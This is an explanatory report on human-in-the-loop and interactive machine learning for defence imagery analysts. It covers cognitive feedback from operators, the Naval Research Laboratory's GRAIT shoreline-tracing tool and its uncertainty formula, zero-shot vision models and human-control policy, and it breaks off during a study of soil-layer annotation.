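# Human-in-the-loop machine learning for defence analysts and cognitive feedback from operators

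## Defence analysts, learning machines and cognitive feedback: the basic terms

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people supply, check or correct what a machine-learning model learns or outputs. In defence, those people are often analysts, subject experts who interpret satellite images, radar, sonar, text or vehicle tracks and report their findings to commanders and governments. The model automates part of this interpretation, and analysts can spot many of its mistakes. In cognitive feedback, the machine also receives signs of how the analyst is coping or thinking, such as a button press meaning "too much" or a measurement of pupil size, and adapts to them.

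An operator is anyone who works a military system in real time, including analysts and drone pilots. These jobs differ, so a research result from people flying simulated drones may not carry over to people reading radar images.

### What a defence analyst does

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Analyst (Imagery Intelligence)* (2009) describes one type of defence analyst job at the US agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps. These analysts request and interpret images, fill intelligence databases, and produce written, graphic and spoken reports. Most of the work concerns foreign military forces, weapons proliferation and treaty monitoring, though the description also lists disaster assessment and counternarcotics.

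The best account of an analyst's ordinary working day comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory. Cole, Stevens-Adams and colleagues (2014) interviewed and watched two radar imagery analysts for about 50 hours for *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to a Synthetic Aperture Radar System*. Synthetic aperture radar sends out its own pulses and builds a picture of the ground from the echoes, so it works in almost any weather. Each day the analysts log in and look for new images, sensor data and reports. They read what other agencies have reported about the area and check it against the radar images. They also look at weather, farming and animal movements, which can help explain changes on the ground. From this they produce a list of everything that happened in a given area over a given period, which they call "ground truth". The owners of the radar use the list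 to judge how well their system is performing. Some days the imagery does not arrive, or the equipment is slow, and a repair can take weeks.

Two analysts is a very small sample, and the researchers could not use recording software because the site was classified. But related work at the same laboratory is consistent with these findings. *Hierarchical task analysis of a synthetic aperture radar analysis process* (Adams, Cole and Mcnamara, 2014) describes analysts using radar images, written reports and PowerPoint slides to decide, after the fact, whether an important event took place.

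Analysts need training to read radar images. McNamara, Cole and colleagues explain in *Ethnographic Methods for Experimental Design* that these images look much like black-and-white photographs, but their shadows line up with the position of the radar, not the sun. What analysts look for also depends on the mission. An analyst monitoring the environment may look for slight changes in ground height over hundreds of square miles, month by month, while an analyst looking for smugglers in the same region needs signs of activity over a few tens of square miles and a much shorter time. When about twelve analysts worked through several dozen images for the researchers, they relied heavily on two types of image, although their training prescribed more. Software designed only from the training manual would therefore not have matched the way they worked.

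Other analysts work differently, and their work is changing. The US Air Force used to assign each analyst to the data from one aircraft type. According to Carriere, in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*, it finished moving in 2025 to teams that start from a problem and use whatever sources help, including machine-learning tools as aids. Analysts also have a good deal of routine work that they could hand over to such tools. Lopez's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* reports a manager's estimate, not a time study, of how they divide their time. Susan Kalweit, speaking as director of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, estimated that analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activities in familiar places, and less than a tenth on unfamiliar activities in unfamiliar places.

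Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman (2020), in *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback*, think it unreasonable to expect analysts to know any machine learning. The three, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, want tools that subject experts can use without touching the model's settings. Employers have since begun to ask for more. Novelly (2026), in *Want to join NGA?*, reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) wants recruits with AI skills, and Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*, reported that both new and current staff need training in AI and data management. But a 2026 NGA job posting requires experience with mapping software and structured analysis, and lists coding and data science only as desirable, so it is still safer to design for analysts who cannot repair a model.

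### How a model learns from examples

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of several categories. Given a small patch of a radar image, it might output "vehicle track" or "no track". A label is the correct category for an example, normally supplied by a person. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The aim is for the model to sort new patches correctly too. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, compare this to how people learn a concept through repeated exposure to samples of it. They also warn that people label inconsistently. A person's idea of what counts as a track can shift over an afternoon, and the model will learn that inconsistency from the labels.

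An uncertainty estimate is a model's estimate of how likely its guess is to be wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 20 guesses and gives each a 10% chance of error. If those figures are accurate, about two of the guesses will be wrong (20 × 0.1 = 2), and the analyst knows roughly how many corrections to expect. If the figures are too low, the analyst will have more errors to correct than expected.

Four more terms describe when and how a model gets its examples.

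Active learning means choosing examples for a person to label so that each label improves the model as much as possible. These are usually the examples the model is least certain about. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) note that this reduces the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy in sorting texts and recognising objects. But it can also wear people out. In one experiment they describe, people teaching a robot by example found its constant questions annoying, and some said they had stopped thinking about what they were teaching. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) criticises active learning more generally for assuming that people are content to be efficient labelling machines.

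Online learning means updating a model after each new example instead of retraining it in bulk. A cold start means beginning a task with no labelled examples, so the model's first guesses are likely to be poor and the analyst's first few corrections have a large effect. Concept drift is a change in incoming data that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, a classifier trained on summer images may start missing vehicle tracks once snow falls.

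### Interactive machine learning

In interactive machine learning, a user confirms or corrects a model's guesses during the task, and the model learns at once. According to Amershi and colleagues, Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen introduced the term to human-computer interaction research in 2003 with a program called Crayons. The user brushed over parts of a picture to mark them as foreground or background. The program immediately used these marks to divide up the whole picture, and the user then brushed over the areas it had got wrong. Film and music recommendations are a more familiar example, since a "dislike" promptly changes the next suggestions.

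The older way of working is much slower than interactive learning. Amershi and colleagues describe machine-learning specialists who grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, and the specialists adjusted the settings before the next one. Interactive learning replaces these meetings with many small updates to the model in one sitting, so that the user can see what a correction did.

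Dudley and Kristensson divide such a system into the data, the model, the interface and the analyst, and Michael and colleagues use the same four parts for defence. For the radar analysts above, the data would be the images, and the model would be a classifier that looks for tracks. The interface would be the screen and mouse the analyst uses to see and change the classifier's guesses.

The parts work together in a cycle of guess, verify, correct and learn:

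1. The software takes a manageable batch of data. It can use active learning to pick the batch from an archive, or take the data in order of arrival if they come as a stream.
2. The model's guesses for that batch appear on the screen.
3. The analyst verifies every guess and corrects the wrong ones.
4. The model trains on the result straight away, and the next batch appears.

While the analyst is off duty, the computer can train more thoroughly on everything labelled so far. An organisation can keep one central model that combines the work of many analysts, or let each analyst train a local one. A shoreline-mapping tool that Michael built with other colleagues follows this cycle.

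The model learns from confirmations as well as corrections, so an error that the analyst accepts enters the training data as if it were correct. This makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, more harmful than in a system whose model stays fixed.

Many human-in-the-loop systems have a fixed model. For example, an analyst might receive a list of detected vehicles, delete three false ones and sign off the rest. This improves the list but doesn't change the classifier, which will probably make the same kinds of mistake tomorrow. It still counts as human-in-the-loop machine learning because a person checks the output. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, likewise treat interactive machine learning as one form of human-in-the-loop machine learning.

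The phrase "human in the loop" causes confusion because different fields mean different things by it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses it for oversight, where a person monitors a system and intervenes when necessary. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses it for an AI that does the task alone and passes exceptions and doubtful cases to a person, while "AI-in-the-loop" means that an expert does the work with AI as an aid. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* treats the human mainly as a source of labels and advice for a model that controls the decision. Saying that a system such as Maven, the US military's software for finding objects in imagery, keeps a human in the loop therefore does not establish whether its model learns from that human, that is, whether a correction changes the model's later predictions.

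### Cognitive feedback

A correction gives the model the right answer, but it doesn't show that the analyst is exhausted, or is about to switch the tool off after fixing eight guesses out of ten. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity, and Michael and colleagues argue that a system working from the data alone will sometimes get the analyst's workload badly wrong. If the system offers too few guesses at a time, the analyst has to slow down to its pace and may lose attention. If too many of its guesses are wrong, doing the job by hand is quicker. They propose cognitive feedback, which is information about the operator's mental state or judgement that the machine uses to adapt. They distinguish three kinds by the source of the information.

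Self-reported feedback is what the operator states, by questionnaire or button. For example, a running app may ask how hard today's run felt and shorten the next one if the answer is "too hard". Michael and colleagues suggest asking analysts a similarly simple question before each round of corrections: whether the workload is too little, too much or fine. The operator can also report a judgement. If the software could show that it was relying on where a shoreline used to be, the analyst could reply that colour matters more. Self-report is easy to build, but answering is extra work, and one button cannot show which part of a complicated job is causing the trouble.

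Implicit feedback is what the machine infers from a person's behaviour or body signals, without asking. Some cars, for example, infer drowsiness from steering and suggest a break. For operators, the signals include pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance and EEG (electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp). Pupils tend to widen under heavy mental load and may narrow with fatigue. Such a signal means little until researchers have matched it to known levels of load, which often takes controlled experiments with the particular interface.

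An analyst's behaviour on the screen can also serve as implicit feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes ForceSpire, a program that infers an analyst's reasoning from how they move documents around the display, and rearranges the other documents to match. ForceSpire infers the analyst's judgement rather than their workload.

Modelled feedback comes from a computer simulation of the operator, usually built on a cognitive architecture, which is a general computer model of human memory, attention and action. ACT-R is a widely used cognitive architecture. Researchers have used it to find the moments of high mental load when people use a smartphone. A phone could use such a simulation to hold back a notification when the interruption would make the simulated user lose their place. Operators do not have to wear sensors or answer questions, but the machine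 adapts to a simulated person who may differ a good deal from the real operator.

*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) instead divides human feedback into explicit, implicit and mixed, and claims that explicit feedback takes the person the most effort. This classification does not include simulation, which is one reason to prefer the naval researchers' version. However, Michael and colleagues only proposed theirs in the 2020 article. They ran no experiment on cognitive feedback, and noted a general lack of such studies, especially in defence. Much of the relevant evidence comes from related research on adaptive aiding, which is automation that gives more or less help depending on the operator's measured state.

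Psychologists who study judgement were using the phrase "cognitive feedback" decades earlier to mean information given to the person rather than collected from them. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information?*, list three components: information about the task, such as how closely each clue is related to the outcome; information about the person's own thinking, such as how much weight they have been giving each clue; and information about how well the two match. The scheme is associated with the lens model, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe as a framework for studying how people use imperfect clues to judge something they cannot observe directly.

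"Cognitive feedback" can mean two things. Here it means only the information about the operator that the machine uses to adapt. Information given to operators about how they weigh evidence is called "judgement feedback". An analyst who presses a button marked "too much" gives cognitive feedback. If the screen then shows that she has been relying on weather reports more than their record justifies, she receives judgement feedback.

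## Why defence analysis suits a machine that learns from its user

In 2020, Michael and colleagues wrote that many defence organisations were very slow to adopt machine learning, perhaps because analysts did not trust the tools or did not get more done with them. They proposed letting analysts train the tools as they work. They argued that this suits defence because labels are scarce, the data keep changing, computers in the field are weak, and much of what analysts know is hard to write down. Defence organisations also want a person to be accountable for the result, which is a reason to keep a person involved but doesn't require the model to learn from that person.

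### Scarce labels

A defence organisation usually can't pay thousands of online workers to label its images, as a company might for photographs of shop fronts. The images may be secret, and most people could not label them correctly. Michael and colleagues mention this lack of crowd workers and add that military technology keeps changing, so old labels go out of date.

Labelled military images are hard to find, even outside secret archives. Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *RRS-10K* that most collections are proprietary or only partly open, and that the one most similar to theirs had just 300 hand-labelled images. They assembled 10,738 satellite images of military sites in 24 countries. GPT-5.4 drafted questions and answers about the images, other models drew boxes and outlines around objects, and people then corrected the drafts. Correcting a machine's guesses is therefore already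 a practical way to make labels, although the drafting models apparently stayed the same throughout.

Interactive learning gets its labels from the analyst's ordinary work. But one analyst can produce perhaps a few hundred labels in a shift, so the method only works if the model can learn from that few.

### Data that change between regions and missions

Michael and colleagues say that a defence tool has to adapt from one region to the next at the analyst's pace. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) describes pronounced shifts in viewpoint, scale and sensor characteristics in four public collections of aerial images. The mission can also change. The radar analysts, for example, might look for slow ground movement one month and smugglers the next.

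The analyst is usually the first to see that a model has stopped working, which seems a better argument for interactive learning than label scarcity. A central team that maintains the model has to hear about the problem, collect new labels, retrain the model and send it out again. An analyst with an interactive tool can start fixing the model within minutes. However, analysts can only correct the errors they notice. If new terrain hides vehicles from both the analyst and the model, the model does not improve. A model that adapts quickly to desert images may also get worse at forest images.

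### Limited computing and connections in the field

Computing power and spare time can be scarce near the front line, and Michael and colleagues point out that most interactive systems run on desktop computers. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, note that an enemy or the environment can also cut communications. An analyst who is cut off can't report errors and wait for a new model, so a tool that learns on the spot is useful.

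Limited hardware is a weaker reason for interactive learning than it was, because many analysts work at fixed sites with good equipment and small computers can now run much better models than they could in 2020. Lai and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that they ran with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, averaged 67.64% on their military images, while the best commercial model averaged 71.43%. Researchers are also developing models that need no connection, as in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026). But a tool that can learn locally still has an advantage where connections are lacking.

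### Expertise that is hard to write down

Arthur, Ayers and colleagues at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency made this argument in *Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 industry report, where they wrote that "we can automate the 'GEO' but we cannot automate the 'INT'". They meant that software can find and locate objects, but working out what those objects mean takes history, engineering, psychology and reports from other sources. They ran no experiment and relied on professional experience and a comparison with London taxi drivers, but Lai and colleagues' results fit the claim fairly well. Their best model chose the right type of site 87.85% of the time, but the right purpose for a facility only 66.74% of the time.

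With interactive learning, experts do not have to turn their knowledge into rules. This works when the evidence is in the image. If an analyst rejects a "vehicle track" because they read in a report that a farmer ploughed there yesterday, the model receives the image with the label "no track" but not the report. It may then learn to ignore real tracks that look similar. Interactive learning therefore suits the narrower, more visual parts of the job.

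Arthur and colleagues also expect analysts who look at less imagery to become less sensitive to faint signs in it, and they criticise automation that leaves people merely validating results. The criticism partly applies to an interactive tool too, since an analyst who confirms its guesses all day is mostly validating.

### The all-or-nothing problem

Michael and colleagues describe a more practical difficulty with ordinary automation, in which a model processes a whole image and then returns the result. A good result saves the analyst a lot of time, but a bad one can take longer to correct than to redo from scratch. They think this "all-or-nothing" outcome is the most likely reason mapping agencies have not widely adopted automatic methods for tracing lakes and other regions, but they give no measurements to support this.

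In a made-up example, an analyst has to draw boxes around 100 buildings. Drawing each box by hand takes 6 seconds, so the whole job takes 600 seconds. If a model draws the boxes instead, the analyst spends 2 seconds checking each one and another 8 seconds fixing each wrong one, 2 to delete it and 6 to draw a new one.

| Boxes wrong | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 s | 80 s | 4 min 40 s |
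| 50 | 200 s | 400 s | 10 min |
| 80 | 200 s | 640 s | 14 min |

More generally, let *m* be the time to do one item by hand, *c* the time to check a guess, *f* the extra time to fix a wrong one, and *p* the share of guesses that are wrong. The model saves time only if *c* + *pf* < *m*, or *p* < (*m* − *c*)/*f*. In this example, *p* must be below (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, so the model has to get more than half the boxes right. This calculation leaves out the time spent looking for buildings the model missed, and including it would make automation look worse.

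Now suppose that the model offers 10 boxes at a time and learns from each batch. It gets 8 wrong in the first batch, 4 in the second, and 1 in each batch after that. With 20 errors in total, the job takes 200 + (20 × 8) = 360 seconds, or 6 minutes. An analyst who gives up on the model after the first batch loses only 24 seconds compared with working by hand (84 seconds instead of 60). Small batches therefore limit the time lost to a bad model, even before it has learned anything.

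These numbers depend on the model learning quickly, which a real tool may not do. Michael and colleagues give an example in which a tool placed 10 points on a map and got 8 wrong. They also describe a translation program that suggests a new translation after the user corrects the first wrong letter of a sentence. For each user action, it produced twice the translation quality of a non-interactive method, but its developers did not test whether translators found the work easier.

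### What interactive learning costs

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that an interactive tool needs an interface designed around one particular task, so a tool for tracing lakes will not help someone who is labelling video. Developers have to build and study each tool separately, whereas they can often reuse an ordinary model by changing its categories and settings.

Interactive models were also weaker, because they have to retrain quickly between batches, which rules out many powerful but slow methods. In 2020, deep learning, which uses large neural networks and normally needs a lot of data, could process more data and classify it faster than interactive models could.

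The last drawback is overfitting, which happens when a model relies on something that was true of its earlier examples but has little to do with the right answer. Interactive models are prone to it because they learn from a short run of similar examples. The shoreline tool learned where the water's edge had been and made mistakes when the lake shrank. The usual remedies are to adjust the model's settings or add more varied data, but both generally take too long for someone waiting for the next batch. Overfitting can also make the model's uncertainty estimates too low.

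### Do general-purpose models remove the need for labels?

When Michael and colleagues wrote their article, a model usually needed many labelled examples of each thing it had to find. General-purpose models can now try to identify a new category from its name alone, which researchers call "zero-shot" use. If this worked well on military images, there would be much less reason to collect labels from analysts.

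General-purpose models often work quite well on ordinary overhead imagery. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that they matched or beat models built for overhead images on several tasks, with no extra training. The image-search scores in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (2026) partly support this. PE-Core, a general-purpose model, beat the older specialist model RemoteCLIP on all six test collections. But at the smaller image size, a newer specialist model beat PE-Core on four of the six, twice by about a point or less and twice by more than five points. Ma and colleagues also report weak spatial reasoning and poor handling of fine detail. They warn that some test images may have been in the models' training data, an advantage the models would not have with secret images.

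Performance on military images is less even. Lai and colleagues tested 43 vision-language models, and Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average score, 71.43%. Counting and locating objects were harder. When the models had to draw a box around a described object, GPT-5.4 came first with 49.89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was next with 25.80%, and most of the open models scored close to zero. The test itself may explain some of these results. Gemini-3-Flash scored zero at drawing boxes despite leading overall, possibly because it gave coordinates in the wrong format. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, since it wrote the object descriptions. Lai and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2026, so the results leave out newer models, which may well do better.

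One experiment shows how much a single example from a person can help a model. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026) tested SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines every instance of a requested object, on overhead images with 20 categories such as ships, harbours and overpasses. Performance was measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a model finds more of the objects, boxes them more closely and raises fewer false alarms. SAM 3 scored 11.67 when given only the object's name, and 67.35 when given a box around one real example in the same image instead of the name.

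The second score is too high because it counts the example the model was given and covers only categories present in the image. When the researchers supplied both names and boxes, and also made SAM 3 search by name for absent categories, it still scored 65.08. But every test with boxes gave the model the location of one of the objects, whereas an analyst searching for a hidden missile launcher has to find the first one unaided.

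The low score for names alone may also depend on how people use the model. *SegEarth-OV3* (2025) reports strong results from SAM 3 across 20 overhead datasets, with two simple adaptations and no further training. Its main task was sorting every pixel into a category, such as road or water, which does not require separating one vehicle from the next.

The label-scarcity argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, but it still holds for rare equipment, exact locations and probably new sensors. For common objects, a name or a single box may now replace many labels. This also reduces two of the drawbacks above, because users can specify almost any object by drawing a box, and the model that processes the box can be large and powerful.

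However, SAM 3 does not learn from the boxes an analyst draws. Each box applies only to the image in which the analyst draws it. An analyst with 500 images of the same unusual vehicle would have to box it 500 times, while a model that learned from the first few boxes might find the rest itself. Dabaja and Celik suggest light additional training as the next step. An interactive tool could use the analyst's boxes as examples for that training, but none of these experiments tested such a tool or measured how much time it would save.

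### Accountability is a separate argument

Arthur and colleagues imagine a ship lost because an automatically updated sea chart had an unknown bias in the area where the ship was sailing. They ask who would be to blame, and leave the question open. Having a person check the chart partly answers it, equally well whether or not the model learns from the corrections. Learning can make accountability harder, because the version of the model that made the error may not be the one that testers approved.

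Defence policies likewise call for human involvement and responsibility, but not for learning. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), describes the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 as guidelines for developing AI in line with the ministry's ethical principles. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a UK government defence laboratory, cite the ministry's wider approach, under which the level of human control can vary with the system and its context, but "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". The ministry also opposes AI weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle.

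The best-known rule in the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires in its 2023 version that weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. An analyst's tool for finding vehicle tracks would not normally fall under it. Even for weapons, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

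NATO researchers have tried to define human control more exactly. Their working description, which Boardman and McNeish quote, is that people can make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team listed six things that control depends on, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible actions
- the ability to change the system's behaviour
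- enough time to do so
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

Interactive learning helps with the second, since every correction changes the model. But it may weaken the last, because a model that changes all day is harder to predict. Someone who has to approve hundreds of guesses in a few minutes also lacks time and probably understanding. Boardman and McNeish report that diplomats call this "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame.

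### The "sticking plaster" objection

In LASR's article, Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal argues that a human in the loop is not enough to make military AI secure. People may be too slow to supervise systems that act on their own, and they can't catch problems they can't see, such as data that an enemy has manipulated. The explanations they receive may come from an AI and hide the real reason for a decision. Nelson wants systems that are robust without human help and tested under real-world conditions.

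Manipulated data are a particular problem for interactive learning, because a doctored image that fools both the model and the analyst also ends up in the training data.

One reply is that people can exercise control before a system runs. Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible, for example when a system has to respond too fast. They suggest that in those cases commanders can set limits in advance on where, when and how it operates, and on when it must stop. Designers, testers and trainers also contribute to control. This addresses the point about speed, but much of what Nelson says still holds, since the person watching the screen becomes only one safeguard among many.

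Another reply is that AI still needs people for practical reasons. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) argue in *What, Why and When?* that military AI is brittle, meaning it can fail in surprising ways and enemies can fool it, and that armed forces have little reason to field weapons they cannot predict. AI has improved a good deal since then, but enemies in war still have good reason to look for new ways to fool it.

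Nelson doesn't propose removing people either. He calls the human in the loop a temporary and necessary safeguard, and accepts that it works well in low-risk, slower-paced settings. Much image analysis is done at that slower pace, for example when radar analysts work out after the fact what happened in an area. The objection is stronger when an analyst's output goes straight to people choosing targets, because a mistake can kill people and there may be only minutes to check the output.

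## How an analyst trains a model while working: mapping a shoreline

GRAIT, the Geospatial Region Application Interface Toolkit, is the US Naval Research Laboratory's tool for mapping shorelines. *A General Framework for Human-Machine Digitization of Geographic Regions* (Michael et al., 2019) describes the method behind it. An analyst uses GRAIT to trace the edge of a region, such as a lake, on an overhead image. The finished outline is a set of points joined by straight lines. Traced shorelines can help with safe navigation, search and rescue, and route planning for vessels and aircraft.

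Automatic methods for mapping shorelines already existed, but most suited only one type of region and one type of sensor. Someone had to tune their settings or prepare a training set by hand. GRAIT starts untrained and learns from the analyst's tracing. Its mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand, and its developers have described a case where it failed.

### One round of tracing

The analyst begins by showing the software roughly what to trace. In the patent on the underlying method, *Human-assisted machine learning through geometric manipulation and refinement* (Irving, Michael and colleagues, 2021), the user names a region, such as "vegetation", and picks a colour for it. The untrained software then draws a first line, which is usually wrong. In a later version, the analyst first right-clicks near the middle of the region. The software puts a triangle there, and the analyst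 drags its corners out to the region's edge.

After that, the work follows the usual cycle of guess, verify, correct and learn:

1. The software proposes new points on the outline. It looks for the right place for each one along a "search line", a straight line that crosses the outline, usually at a right angle.
2. The analyst drags the wrong points to the water's edge and leaves the right ones alone.
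3. The analyst presses a button to finish the batch. GRAIT counts every untouched point as correct.
4. The software labels the pixels on each search line. Those on one side of the point become "water" and those on the other side become "not water".
5. The model trains on these labels, and the next batch appears.

The direction of the search lines depends on the shoreline's shape. On a beach seen from above, the shoreline runs from one side of the image to the other, so the search lines can all be parallel. Around a lake, they can run at right angles to the outline or spread out from a point in the middle.

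Search lines produce many labels for little work. If a search line is 200 pixels long, the analyst labels all 200 with a single drag of the mouse, or by leaving the point alone. This helps a lot from a cold start, although the model learns much less from 200 neighbouring pixels than it would from 200 in different places, because neighbouring pixels look so alike.

Search lines can also produce wrong labels. On a winding lake, a line may leave the water, cross a strip of land and enter the water again, so no single point can separate water from land. Irving and colleagues suggest raising the uncertainty of a point on such a line and showing fewer points in the next round.

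### Sorting pixels by their nearest neighbours

GRAIT uses K nearest neighbours, one of the simplest classifiers, because it needs one that can learn in the short time between two batches. The software describes each pixel by a list of numbers called features. In later shoreline experiments, these were the pixel's red, green and blue values, its brightness, and its row and column in the image. To classify a new pixel, the software finds the *K* labelled pixels with the most similar features and assigns the most common label among them. If *K* is 3 and the three nearest pixels are water, water and sand, the new pixel is classified as water.

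The software trains this classifier simply by adding labelled pixels to its collection, and they can affect the next guess. This is the simplest form of online learning. The patent application *Method and System for Optimization of a Human-Machine Team* (2024) describes a version that learns in two stages. While the analyst works on an image, the software learns from the search lines. Once the outline is finished, every pixel in the image has a known label, so the software replaces the search-line pixels with a random 1% of the image's pixels, which gives it more varied examples. But the collection still grows with every image, and a very large one makes the classifier slow.

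The classifier sorts pixels, while the analyst wants a point on the water's edge. In *An Interactive Machine Learning Approach to 3D Geographical Region Annotation*, Studer, Dennis and Michael (2022) list three rules for getting from one to the other. The difference shows up on an untidy search line. Suppose that a line of 12 pixels runs from water to land, and that the classifier scores each pixel from 0 (surely land) to 1 (surely water):

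0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.45, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

The third pixel is a small boat, and pixels 6 to 9 are wet sand.

| Rule | Where it puts the point | Result on this line |
|---|---|---|
| Best edge | At the biggest change between two neighbouring pixels | Beside the boat, which is wrong |
| Split point | Where the most water pixels fall on one side and the most land pixels on the other | Between pixels 6 and 7 |
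| Near continuous | In the middle of a run of pixels the classifier is unsure about | Between pixels 7 and 8 |

The best edge rule should work well on a crisp shoreline with nothing floating near it. The other two rules handle clutter better, and near continuous seems the most suitable for a blurred boundary. Studer and colleagues let the user choose the rule because the best one depends on the image. The later shoreline experiments used near continuous.

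### The uncertainty formula

GRAIT also estimates how far to trust each classification. Studer and colleagues give this formula for the uncertainty of one pixel:

*U* = 1 − |Σ (2*C* − 1)/(1 + Δ)ⁿ| / *K*

- *U* is the pixel's uncertainty, between 0 and 1.
- *K* is the number of nearest labelled pixels that vote.
- Σ means "add up the results for all *K* neighbours".
- *C* is a neighbour's label, 1 for water and 0 for anything else. This makes 2*C* − 1 equal to +1 or −1, so opposing votes cancel out.
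- Δ is the distance between the features of the new pixel and those of the neighbour. It is 0 when they are identical.
- *n* is the number of features.
- The vertical bars remove any minus sign, because a confident "not water" is as certain as a confident "water".

Suppose a pixel has four features and three neighbours. The nearest is identical to it and is water, the next is also water, and the furthest is land.

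| Distance Δ | Label *C* | 2*C* − 1 | (1 + Δ)⁴ | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1 | 5.0625 | +0.198 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 16 | −0.0625 |

The votes add up to about 1.135. Dividing by 3 gives 0.378, and subtracting that from 1 gives an uncertainty of about 0.62.

The uncertainty is this high, despite an identical neighbour and a two-to-one majority, because votes lose weight very quickly with distance. The second neighbour has only a fifth of the weight of the first, and the third has a sixteenth. Even if all three neighbours were water, the uncertainty would be 0.94 if each lay at a distance of 1. The formula therefore gives a high value both when the neighbours disagree and when the pixel looks unlike anything the analyst has labelled.

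Studer and colleagues describe the scale the wrong way round. They write that 0 means no certainty, "essentially, a coin-toss", and 1 means absolute certainty, but in their formula three identical neighbours with the same label give *U* = 0. The 2024 patent application has nearly the same formula and correctly defines *U* as the likelihood of an incorrect classification.

But *U* can't be a literal probability of error either. When the votes cancel out exactly, *U* is 1, although a guess between two categories would still be right about half the time. So the 0.62 in the example doesn't mean that the pixel has a 62% chance of being misclassified. According to Michael and colleagues, the 2019 study showed a statistical correlation between its uncertainty calculations and whether a point was in the right place. That is enough to rank points from safest to riskiest, but to predict how many are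 wrong, the tool would need accurate error rates.

### How many points to show

GRAIT controls the analyst's workload by using its uncertainty estimates to limit each batch to about two expected errors. If each point has an estimated error rate of 0.2, a batch can contain ten points. At a rate of 0.5 it can contain only four, and at 0.05 it can contain 40. The batches therefore get bigger as the model improves, without the analyst changing a setting.

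Two mistakes per batch is an average, so some batches will have more even if the estimates are perfect. If ten points each have a 0.2 chance of error and the errors are independent, about one batch in nine has no mistakes and about one in eight has four or more. Errors on a real shoreline probably cluster, since a shadow or a patch of weed can cause errors at several neighbouring points, and this would make very good and very bad batches more common.

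The accuracy of the estimates matters more. If the tool sizes each batch to contain two errors, the actual number will be 2 × (true error rate ÷ estimated error rate). When the estimate is half the true rate, the analyst gets four errors instead of two. When it is twice the true rate, the analyst gets one error in a batch half the size it could have been, and has to wait for the tool more often.

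Irving and colleagues describe a simpler control that doesn't rely on these estimates alone. The software can set the size of the next batch based on how many points the analyst moved in the last one. This evidence comes from the analyst, but only after they have done the work.

### Which points to show

The software also has to select where on the outline to put its next points. Irving and colleagues write that it can put them where it is most uncertain, as in most active learning, or where it is least uncertain, so that the line it draws is more reliable.

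With a limit of two expected errors, the choice also changes the analyst's work. If the software picks doubtful points, the analyst gets small batches in which a large share of the points need moving. If it picks safe ones, the analyst gets long batches that are mostly right, and the model learns less from each. An analyst in a hurry would probably prefer the safe points at first, but would still have to trace the difficult stretches of shoreline eventually.

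Choosing the most uncertain guesses only helps if the uncertainty measure finds the errors, and some measures don't. Chiaburu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Expert-AI Collaboration for Efficient Soil Horizon Annotation*, tested this on the similar problem of finding the boundaries between soil layers in photographs of metre-deep pits. They ranked a model's guesses by uncertainty and replaced the most uncertain ones with the right answers, to simulate corrections by an expert with limited time.

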